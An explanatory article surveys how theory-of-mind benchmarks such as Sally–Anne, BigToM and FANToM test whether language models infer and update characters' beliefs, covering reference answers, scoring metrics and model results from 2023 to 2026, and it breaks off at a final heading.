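# Testing whether language models can infer and update other people's beliefs

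## What a belief-tracking test asks and where its correct answers come from

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. The term goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then tested children for it, and more recently computer scientists have tested large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A belief-tracking test covers one part of theory of mind. The model reads a story, conversation or interview and has to state what a person in it believes, or will believe after learning something new.

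Assistants need to track people's beliefs in everyday tasks. Suppose a colleague moves a meeting from two o'clock to four while the user is away from the shared calendar. The assistant has read the updated calendar, but the user still thinks the meeting is at two. If the user asks, "What should I prepare before the meeting?", a helpful reply mentions the change first. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) names missed information and outdated beliefs among the things that useful replies depend on.

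### The Sally–Anne test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task in 1983. Children aged three to nine watched a protagonist put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while the protagonist was away. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, a child can answer correctly only by representing the other person's belief as wrong, given what the child knows. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified the task for children with autism, and their version, the Sally–Anne test, became the standard.

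The Sally-Anne test uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move and now has a false belief that the marble is still there. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) reports that children over four usually answer correctly, while younger children usually point to the box.

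The test is informative because Anne moves the marble. If it had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without considering what Sally believes. After the move, that answer is wrong because Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

A test of a language model must also distinguish the model's own belief from the truth in the story and from what the model says Sally believes. In the story, the marble is in the box. The model's own belief, in the thin sense of what it answers when someone asks where the marble is, may differ from the truth because models can misread stories. The test scores the model's answer about Sally's belief. A model that skipped the sentence in which Anne moves the marble would answer "the basket" and score a point without having separated Sally's view from its own. A second question about where the marble really is would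 reveal the mistake. The same distinction applies to opinions. If a woman rates her support for surveillance cameras at 8 out of 10, the correct prediction is 8, whatever the model would answer for itself and whatever the research on cameras and crime shows.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Bloom and German (2000) argue that the task is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false. The child must follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. A child who slips at any of these steps gives the same wrong answer as one who doesn't understand false belief.

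Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. In the second-order version of the test, Sally also peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, without Anne noticing. The experimenter then asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is still the basket, even though Sally knows the marble has moved. Children typically answer correctly only after the age of six.

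Braüner and colleagues trace both answers to what they call a "principle of inertia": a person's belief persists over time unless the person gets information to the contrary. In the first-order story, the child applies the principle to Sally, who received no such information. In the second-order story, the child also has to see that Anne is applying the principle to Sally. Anne thinks Sally saw nothing, so she expects Sally's belief to stay the same. In Braüner and colleagues' formal versions of this reasoning, the proof for the second-order story contains the proof for the first-order one.

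### Belief states and belief updates

A belief state is what a person believes at one moment. A test can record it as a proposition ("the marble is in the basket"), as a probability, or as a position on a scale. A belief update is the change in that state after the person receives new evidence.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, a test built on interviews with real people about public policy, give these terms a compact notation. A person's belief state at time t is a pair, b(t) = (s, w). Here s is the person's stance, a degree of support from 1 to 10, and w is the set of weights the person puts on various reasons, such as privacy or safety. New evidence e turns the old state into a new one:

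b(t+1) = U(b(t), e)

U stands for whatever the person does with the evidence. In one item from Li and colleagues, the evidence is a hypothetical in which surveillance footage is kept for only two days and checked only after problems. The participant gives a new number, and the model has to predict it. Li and colleagues call such evidence an intervention.

Anyone can write down U for Sally. Her belief switches to the box if she sees the move and stays with the basket if she misses it, whatever kind of person she is. How someone updates an opinion does depend on the person, which is why inferring a belief state may be easier than predicting an update. If someone has spent ten minutes explaining why cameras make her feel safe, a careful reader can more or less recover her stance from her words, but there is no such record of how she would react to evidence she has not yet seen.

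Two people might both rate their support for cameras at 4, one because they worry that somebody will misuse the stored footage and the other because they think the city should spend the money on street lighting. If both learn that the footage will be deleted after two days, the first might well move to 7, while the second has no reason to move. A model given only their initial ratings and this new information could not predict the difference. It would also need their reasons and some estimate of how much it takes to change each person's mind. Any error about their initial ratings would carry over into the prediction.

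This expectation is about opinions and may not hold for every test. In a story where the character plainly watches the marble move, inferring how the character's belief changes is about as easy as inferring what the character believes.

### Where the reference answer comes from

Every score comes from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, the one the test counts as correct. Reference answers are harder to establish for beliefs than for arithmetic, because nobody can look up what another person thinks. Test builders get them from whoever wrote the story, a probability calculation, or the person whose belief is in question.

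**The story's author** can set the correct answer, as in the Sally–Anne test, by deciding who sees what and assuming that everything else stays as it was. This method takes little work and gives clear answers as long as the story contains everything the answer depends on. When Chung and colleagues assembled questions from nine existing theory-of-mind benchmarks (fixed question sets on which researchers compare models), they discarded 50 from a set called BigToM because the stories left out a later event that the reference answer depended on.

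Some problems with labels are less clear-cut than a missing event. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) distinguishes careless mislabelling and unclear task guidelines from legitimate disagreement, in which competent readers reasonably interpret the same text in different ways. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and had 117 people rate the answer options on sliders from 0 to 100. On average, people agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time.

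Seven of those nine benchmarks cover matters such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement, where disagreement is no surprise. The two theory-of-mind sets, BigToM and ToMBench, did not come out much better. Ying and colleagues' figures for the other seven imply an average of about 68% for these two, if all nine count equally. This may be partly because the ToMBench items came from a task built on ambiguous stories. Still, a model that departs from the label on such an item may be answering as many people would.

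The labels correspond to the ends of the slider scale, but a large share of people's ratings fell in between, and people were often confident in these middling ratings. A reader may think that Sally will probably look in the basket, while allowing that she knows Anne's habits, and a question with a single correct option can't capture that judgment.

Some tests get their correct answers from a **probability calculation**. The test builder works out how strongly a character should believe something, normally with Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability the character gave to a hypothesis beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

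Suppose Sally faces one of two bags, each equally likely. Bag A holds three red marbles and one blue, and bag B holds one red and three blue. She watches someone draw a red marble. Multiplying each bag's initial probability by its chance of yielding a red marble gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for bag A and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for bag B. These sum to 0.5, so her probability for bag A is now 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. If she had been out of the room during the draw, it would have stayed at 0.5. The calculation therefore accounts for both degrees of belief and missed events.

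The weakness of Bayes' rule as a source of correct answers is that it describes an ideal reasoner. A real person in Sally's place might say 0.6 or 0.9, and a model that predicted this correctly would lose points. Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a point of comparison because human reasoning deviates from it. Outside games with marbles, someone also has to choose the starting probabilities and decide how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, so the correct answer depends on those choices. Whether a model should reproduce human errors depends on its purpose. Ying and colleagues find no clear general answer. They would keep prejudices out of models but consider some other biases essential for modelling human behaviour accurately.

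One source of correct answers is the person's own report. The test's builder asks people what they believe, shows them an intervention, and asks again. This requires no theory of rational belief, and two people can have different correct answers to the same question. It seems the most relevant kind of reference answer for predicting real people, but it is expensive to collect and noisier than it looks. Li and colleagues warn that participants may simplify or rationalise their views, or revise their explanations during the interview, and that a number on a scale can hide ambiguity or several motives. If the intervention is hypothetical, participants report how they imagine they would react, which may differ from how they would react. People also fail to reproduce their own earlier answers exactly. Some researchers therefore ask the same questions again later and use the agreement between the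 two sets of answers as an upper reference for models, called the test-retest ceiling.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is exact accuracy, the share of answers identical to the reference answer:

exact accuracy = number of matching answers / number of questions

Chung and colleagues count a garbled or missing answer as wrong, which is the usual practice. Some tests are even stricter and give credit only when a model answers every question in a linked group correctly.

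Exact accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the expected score from random guessing. With k equally likely options, it is 1/k. In the benchmarks that Chung and colleagues collected, the number of options ranges from two in BigToM to fifteen in Hi-ToM, so chance ranges from 50% to just under 7%. A score of 60% is therefore ten points above chance on BigToM and more than fifty points above it on Hi-ToM.

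On a rating scale, exact accuracy throws information away. If a person reports 8, a prediction of 7 is nearly right and a prediction of 1 is hopeless, yet both count as misses. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and reported values, with the sign ignored:

MAE = (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₙ − rₙ|) / n

Here p is the model's prediction, r is the person's report, and n is the number of answers. A lower mean absolute error (MAE) is better. If a model predicts 6 and 7 for two people who report 8 and 7, the distances are 2 and 0 and the MAE is 1.

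A test of belief updates also needs to compare the model with a no-change baseline, which always answers that the person's belief stayed the same. This baseline ignores the evidence and has no theory of mind, but it can still score well because people's beliefs often don't change. The extreme case is a test made up only of stories like Sally's, in which the character misses the event. A program that never updates anyone's belief would get full marks on it, so the builder has to include stories in which the character sees what happened. Surveys have the same problem in a milder form. If 60 out of 100 people give the same number before and after reading an argument, the baseline gets 60% exact accuracy.

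This is easy to miss, as the invented figures below show. Three people rate their support for a policy from 1 to 10, read new evidence, and rate it again.

| Person | Before | After (reference answer) | Model predicts | Model's error | No-change baseline | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The model's errors add up to 4, so its MAE is 4/3, or about 1.33 points on a ten-point scale, and one answer in three is exactly right. The baseline has the same total error and also gets one answer in three exactly right, so by either score the model gained nothing from reading the evidence. The model did predict that A would move up, but it moved C the wrong way, and the two offset each other in the MAE. Tolerance accuracy, which accepts near misses, and directional accuracy, which scores whether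 and which way a belief moved, can distinguish predictors with the same MAE.

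## BigToM: short stories in which a character sees or misses a change

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced BigToM, a set of 5,000 questions about short everyday stories. The main questions come in pairs, based on two versions of a story that differ only in whether the character notices a change.

In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with the oat milk a customer requested for a latte. While she attends to something else, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The true-belief version continues with "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk", while in the false-belief version, she does not see the swap. When asked what Noor believes is in the pitcher, a model should answer almond milk for the first version and oat milk for the second.

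### How the stories and questions work

Each story is built from a causal template, which lists slots and records which ones depend on which. A character's perceptions shape her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires shape her actions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote one sentence for each slot. Gandhi and colleagues combined the sentences into 25 versions of each of 200 stories. In some control versions, a harmless event replaces the swap (a musician starts playing), so Noor's belief stays correct whether or not she notices. Other versions differ in whether the story states her initial belief.

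GPT-4 was tested on stories it had written, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing the steps of a story is different from inferring a missing step, and GPT-4 did not get full marks on its own stories. They also had another model, Claude 2, write a second set. GPT-4 scored about as well on those as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did.

The simplest question type is forward belief: the story says what Noor perceived, and the model infers what she believes. In a forward-action question the model predicts what she will do, either make the latte with the milk in the pitcher or go back to the fridge for oat milk. This requires an extra step through her belief. In symbols, with the sum running over the beliefs she might hold:

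P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief | percept)

A backward-belief question runs the other way. The story reports Noor's action, leaves out whether she saw the swap, and asks what she believes. By Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief)

The last term depends on how likely she was to notice the swap, and the story doesn't say. Some of these items are hard to answer for that reason, and a few are odd. In one, Azola expects a book in a package on her doorstep. Wind blows the package away, and a neighbour replaces it with one containing a scarf. Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book". The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or a scarf. The reference answer is the scarf, but a reader who takes "the package" to mean the one she has just retrieved would say the book.

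### Credit for both versions

As in the Sally–Anne test, a model that overlooked the change would get the false-belief version right by accident. Gandhi and colleagues therefore use a pair score, the share of stories for which the model gets both the false-belief and true-belief versions right.

The pair score is much stricter than average accuracy. The no-change baseline and random guessing both average 50%, but their pair scores are zero and 25%, respectively. The table gives the 2023 results in percent, for stories that state the initial belief and prompts without a worked example. Each cell shows accuracy on the true-belief version, accuracy on the false-belief version, and the pair score.

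| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 43 / 72 / 41 | 76 / 52 / 46 | 35 / 73 / 34 |
| text-davinci-003 | 27 / 98 / 25 | 96 / 31 / 29 | 12 / 96 / 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 / 95 / 31 | 97 / 22 / 20 | 10 / 92 / 7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 62 / 97 / 59 | 99 / 43 / 42 | 29 / 80 / 15 |
| GPT-4 | 91 / 99 / 90 | 98 / 92 / 90 | 62 / 77 / 40 |

On forward belief, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, averaged 62.5% accuracy, but in 75% of the stories it gave the same answer whether or not the character saw the change. Each question has two options, and the correct one flips between the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. The model got only the true-belief version right in 2% of stories and only the false-belief version right in 73%.

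The two averages, 65% and about 60%, also obscure a reversal. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the outdated belief in about 80% of its answers when asked what a character believes, but chose the action that fits the changed situation in almost 90% when asked what the character will do. In Noor's case, this would mean that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk but goes to the fridge for oat milk anyway.

GPT-4 was the exception on forward questions, but on backward belief it got both versions right in 40% of stories. In about 59%, it attributed the same belief to the character whichever action she took. People also found these questions hard. Twenty participants, who saw a worked example first, scored 82% in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition. With one worked example in its prompt, GPT-4 got both versions right in 49% of stories, and in 65% when the example also spelled out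 the reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues caution against concluding much from the 65%, since copying the pattern of the example is enough to solve most items.

Those scores are now out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) includes a table of results from a 2025 study, covering fourteen models and settings on a corrected version of BigToM. The scores range from 93.6% to 99.2%. These are averages, but the difference matters less at that level. If the questions form equal pairs, a model that averages 93.6% must get both questions right in at least 87% of pairs. BigToM can no longer separate strong models from one another. Researchers have since learned more by breaking the task into parts or changing the stories.

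### From what a character saw to what she believes

BigToM's forward questions state whether Noor saw the swap. In most stories, the reader has to work out what a character saw before inferring what the character believes. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured these two steps separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, using 600 stories from ToMi, a 2019 set of template stories similar to the Sally–Anne test. In a typical story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry.

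For perception inference, the model lists who perceived the event in each sentence. For perception-to-belief inference, it receives the correct list and answers the usual question, such as where Lucas will look for the boots. If models fail because they lose track of who was in the room, they should answer correctly when given the list.

Eight models identified the perceivers correctly for 78% of sentences on average, and most did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief stories. On the false-belief questions, they averaged 50% without a list of the perceivers and 52% with it. Jung and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at inferring what characters perceive but poor at inferring beliefs from those perceptions.

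The averages were nearly equal, but some models' scores rose or fell sharply. Claude 3 Haiku rose from 29% to 72% when given the list, while Llama-3 70B fell from 80% to 32%. The list was structured data, with a set of names after each sentence, and this format may have been hard for some models to process. The unchanged average is therefore weaker evidence that the models lack the ability.

In a further experiment, Jung and colleagues used a simple program to delete every sentence that the character had not perceived, and gave the model only what remained. Claude 3 Sonnet then answered 99% of false-belief questions correctly, compared with 38% when it had the full story and the correct list of perceivers. GPT-4 Turbo went from 72% to 99%. Jung and colleagues attribute the gap to weak inhibitory control, meaning a poor ability to suppress irrelevant information.

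The deletion also makes the question easier. Once the program has removed the sentence about the pantry, "Where will Lucas look for the boots?" has the same answer as "Where are the boots?", so the model no longer has to keep Lucas's belief separate from the truth. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies in setting aside a fact that the model has read but the character doesn't know.

The good scores on perception inference also need a qualification, because the prompt included the rule that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere. Applying this rule is easier than inferring without it what a character can perceive, such as whether someone can see into a glass box.

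### Small alterations to familiar stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered a different set of stories, for example by using glass boxes. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had used the original stories to argue that GPT-3.5 handled false beliefs about as well as a nine-year-old. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to the correct continuation of the first story (Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate) and 98% to that of the second (John thinks the cat is in the basket).

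Ullman then made eight changes. The first seven should remove the false belief, and the last asks about someone who never had it.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
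| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

The model's answers barely differed from those it gave for the original stories. They could also change because of irrelevant formatting. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", at 58% probability. A stray double space earlier in the story changed the completion to "chocolate".

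Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would call it 99% successful at multiplying. The failure suggests that it never had a general method.

It is less certain what the failures reveal about belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, edited the transparent-container story in small steps to test different explanations. Their results suggest that models often miss the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Gandhi and colleagues take a similar view. Adding a line saying that the character can see through the object largely corrected GPT-4's errors. On this account, the model makes its mistake in working out what the character can see, before any reasoning about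 belief. That would explain the errors with transparent objects, but it does little to explain those in the stories where Sam filled the bag with popcorn herself or Mark put the cat in the box.

By 2026 most of these alterations no longer fooled the better models. De Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each, because Ullman's originals may have been in newer models' training data. They were interested in reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. Claude was useful because users can switch its thinking off. An answer got full marks if both the result and the explanation were right, and half marks if the model came close or corrected itself when asked why.

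De Haan and colleagues report two questions for each of seven alterations. On the ten questions for five of these alterations, including one with a see-through shoe box, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 70% without. DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and gives it a misleading label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, then reversed its answer when asked why.

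The other two alterations change the story of the moved object, either by making both containers transparent or by replacing "in" with "on". GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent version, and every other score was zero. In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude treated this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

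De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Claude's summary suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised a famous format and applied the usual solution. Such summaries do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The story's wording may also contribute to the failure. Ullman's version says that John looks around the room, but the new one says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a reader could defend "the chest" as his belief at that moment.

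The overall conclusion is that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Comparing Claude with thinking on and off supports the claim about reliability. The claim that training adds no new kind of theory of mind rests largely on earlier work about reasoning in general, and Claude with thinking off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training. There is also only one story per alteration, so a single badly worded item can change a score substantially.

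### Forty-one open models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to find out how common belief tracking is. It used 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In half the versions of each scenario, the first character is present for the move. The order in which the passages mention the two places varies, so that a model can't succeed by repeating the one mentioned last.

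The models did not answer a question. Trott and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

log odds = log P(old location) − log P(new location)

The log odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, they depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. This is a weak test, because a model can pass it by preferring the old location less strongly when David is present, even if it still prefers that location. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, and 613 people who read one passage each reached 82.7%.

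Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but size alone did not close the gap. Seven bigger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, all responded to what the character knew, yet their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. None of the models could reason before completing the sentence, and the sample left out the strongest commercial systems. The results therefore concern what a model learns from the statistics of text and do not establish a limit on what reasoning models can do.

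Both people and models also leaned more towards the old location when the last sentence read "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it read "David looks for the wine in the". The size of this wording effect in people was in the middle of the range for models, but the effect of whether the character saw the move was larger in people than in any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" for claims that are doubtful or false, so a model could learn the association from word patterns alone. The same habit may help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave outdated answers to BigToM's belief questions and up-to-date ones to its action questions.

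### Inside the models

Open models also let researchers examine the computation itself. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this, mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, one character fills a container with, say, beer, and a second fills another with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what one character believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

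In their main method, called a transplant, they run the model on two stories, copy its internal values at one point in the text from the second run into the first, and see how the answer changes. For example, the correct answer to the first story might be coffee, the second drink it mentions. In the other story, the characters appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. They transplant the values at the last symbol before the answer.

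A model processes text in a series of layers, and the result depends on which layer Prakash and colleagues copy. Copying a layer after 56 changes the answer to the first story to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the model has already retrieved the word. Copying a layer between 34 and 52 changes the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the model at that stage holds a pointer meaning "the first drink" rather than a word, because that pointer leads to beer in the first story.

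Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model marks each character, object and drink with its order of appearance, and stores the marks for the character and the object together with the drink. When asked about a character and an object, the model matches their marks to find the position of the right drink, then uses that position to retrieve the word. If the story adds that one character can observe the other, the model creates another mark linking the two and uses it to update the observer's knowledge with what the observed character did. This last step is a form of perception-to-belief inference.

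The switch to "beer" is hard to explain by surface cues such as word association, because beer is the right answer to neither question. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and on BigToM stories. These results are good evidence that when these models get such questions right, they look up who did what in an organised way.

It is weaker evidence that language models keep a false belief separate from the truth. In the basic stories, each container is filled only once, so a character is either right about its contents or has no idea. Noor's case is harder because the model has to remember "oat milk" after the story has replaced it. All 80 test cases were also ones the model had answered correctly, so they reveal little about why it fails. This kind of lookup may work when the text makes clear who saw what, and fail when the reader has to infer this,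 as with Adu and the flower in plain view.

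## FANToM: who knows what in a group conversation

BigToM's narrator says outright whether Noor saw the milk being swapped. People in a conversation rarely announce what they have missed, so a listener has to work it out from who was there at the time. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can do this, using about 10,000 questions on 256 invented group conversations in which people leave and come back while the others keep talking.

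### How the conversations are made

The conversations are small talk about topics such as pets or personal growth, with up to five people present at once. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote them one subtopic at a time. Someone leaves or joins between subtopics. The reason for leaving comes from a list of 64 that includes a coffee break and an expiring parking meter.

Each time someone joined, GPT-4 summarised what that person had missed and wrote questions about it. It then answered each question twice, once from the part of the conversation the person had missed and once from the part they had heard. Both answers were rephrased as statements about the person's belief. The answer from the missed part became the wrong option, and the other became the correct one. The wrong option was designed to share more words with the conversation, so a model that copies the most relevant passage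 will choose it.

Crowdworkers then checked the answers to the two-option belief questions. Kim and colleagues removed the question sets that the workers marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the total.

### Six questions about one fact

In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is gone, the others talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. After she returns, nobody mentions the breed again. FANToM asks about the breed in six ways.

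| Form | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with "golden retriever" and "does not know" as options | Does not know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer to this question? | Yes |
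| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

Anyone who has followed the conversation can answer all six questions, because they all depend on knowing that Kailey was away when the breed came up and that the other three were there. The information-access questions supply the breed, but for the answerability questions the model has to find the breed before it can say who knows it.

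But the forms require different amounts of this knowledge. To answer the belief question, a model only has to know where Kailey was, while a list counts as correct only if the model is right about all four people, because Kim and colleagues give no partial marks. If a model judged each person correctly 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, it would get 66% of four-person lists right. A model can therefore score somewhat lower on lists than on belief questions without being inconsistent.

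### The "All" score

A model gets credit on the "All" score only if it answers every question about a fact correctly. This extends BigToM's pair score from two answers to about a dozen. By Kim and colleagues' counts, an average set contains two multiple-choice belief questions, two list questions and nearly eight yes/no questions, because each yes/no question covers only one person. The free-response question does not count towards "All", though a stricter version of the score includes it.

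Suppose a model answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed, gets all eight yes/no questions right, and lists Linda, David and Sally as the people who could answer the question about the breed. But when asked who knows that Linda has a golden retriever, it lists Kailey as well as the other three. The set scores zero, even though ten of the eleven answers are right.

Kim and colleagues call it illusory theory of mind when a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that require the same reasoning. In the example, the model can hardly have a settled view of what Kailey knows, since it answered both that she knows the breed and that she doesn't.

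A low "All" score can also come from occasional slips. A model that got 95% of single answers right, again with random errors, would pass only 54% of sets of twelve.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3 on "All" and people scored 87.5. Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score to 26.6. These figures are for shortened conversations that keep only the part around someone's absence. With the full conversations, GPT-4 fell to 4.5, or 15.4 with step-by-step reasoning. It did much better on single questions, choosing the correct belief from two options 73.3% of the time, but it got fewer than 40% of the lists right.

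The human score of 87.5% is uncertain because it comes from only 32 sets, solved by 11 computer science students between them. They failed four, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake than the models did, because they answered only the two-option belief questions and the lists. Kim and colleagues considered the yes/no questions redundant for people.

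Kim and colleagues later posted scores for models released in 2024. One of these, Claude 3 Opus, chose the correct belief 79.2% of the time, more often than GPT-4 had in 2023. But it got only 0.8% of the information-access lists right, and its "All" score was 0.2. On a separate group of control sets, in which nobody had missed the fact, it got 96.9% of the information-access lists right. A model that nearly always listed everyone in the conversation would produce these list scores.

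Training on the test's format can greatly raise a model's score. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a small open model from Google, on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on others. Its "All" score rose from 0.1 to 53.7. It nearly matched the students on the two-option belief questions, scoring 93.4% to their 93.8%, but was still less consistent.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested early reasoning models on 64 of the short conversations. DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9 on "All", slightly below the 40.7 that GPT-4o scored with step-by-step prompting. OpenAI's o3-mini never scored above 1.9. The reasoning models scored much lower without extra instructions on how to format their answers, so the "All" score partly measures whether a model writes its answers in the expected form.

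The same paper introduced a method called thought-tracing. A model goes through the conversation from one person's point of view, writes several guesses about what that person is thinking, and gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what the person says next. GPT-4o scored 41.5 with the resulting notes alone and 54.7 with the notes and step-by-step prompting. The notes-only score fell by 17 points when the method didn't record what the person had perceived. Jung and colleagues had found almost no average benefit from giving models a list of perceivers for short stories. A record of what people perceived may be more useful in a conversation, where there is more to keep track of.

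### The 2026 rerun

In 2026 Lukas Frei reran part of FANToM on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. To save time and money, Frei used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the answers in place of the original scoring program.

These changes can't plausibly explain a rise from 12.3 to 67.4, but they make the size of the improvement uncertain. With 174 sets, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The sample's composition probably matters more, because Frei kept the benchmark's mix of facts that someone had missed and facts that everyone had heard, whereas the 2023 figures cover only facts that someone had missed.

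Models do much better on questions about facts that everyone heard, which make up the control sets. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 results, Llama-3 70B scored 0.5% on the main sets and 23.2% on the control sets, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.6% and 18.4%. The posted percentages are consistent with about 230 control sets, roughly a quarter of the 870. If Frei's 67.4% covers both kinds of set and GPT-5.5 passed, say, 90% of the control sets, it passed only about 60% of the main sets.

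The new grader, a language model, probably raises scores too, because it can recognise correct answers in unusual wording. The original program searched yes/no answers for fixed phrases such as "knows" and "does not know", so it could reject those answers. But the language model also makes mistakes. If it misjudged 1% of answers, about 11% of sets would contain at least one misjudged answer.

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) gives some idea of how unreliable such graders can be. In that study, language models identified differences between records of what speakers in a dialogue believed. A manual check of one dialogue found that Claude Sonnet 4 was right 72.5% of the time and o3-mini 87.6%. Comparing two lists of names is much easier, so GPT-5.4 nano should do better. Regrading some of GPT-4's 2023 answers with GPT-5.4 nano would show how much of the improvement comes from the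 grader.

Even if the scoring were identical, GPT-4's score of 26.6 with step-by-step prompting would be a fairer baseline than 12.3 for models that normally reason before they answer. FANToM has been public since 2023, so newer models may also have seen its questions in training, and Flan-T5-XL's results show how much training on similar questions can help.

The true gap between GPT-5.5 and people could be larger or smaller than the remaining 20 points, because the easy sets inflate the model's score and the smaller number of questions per set inflates the students' score.

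### Newer models and plain accuracy

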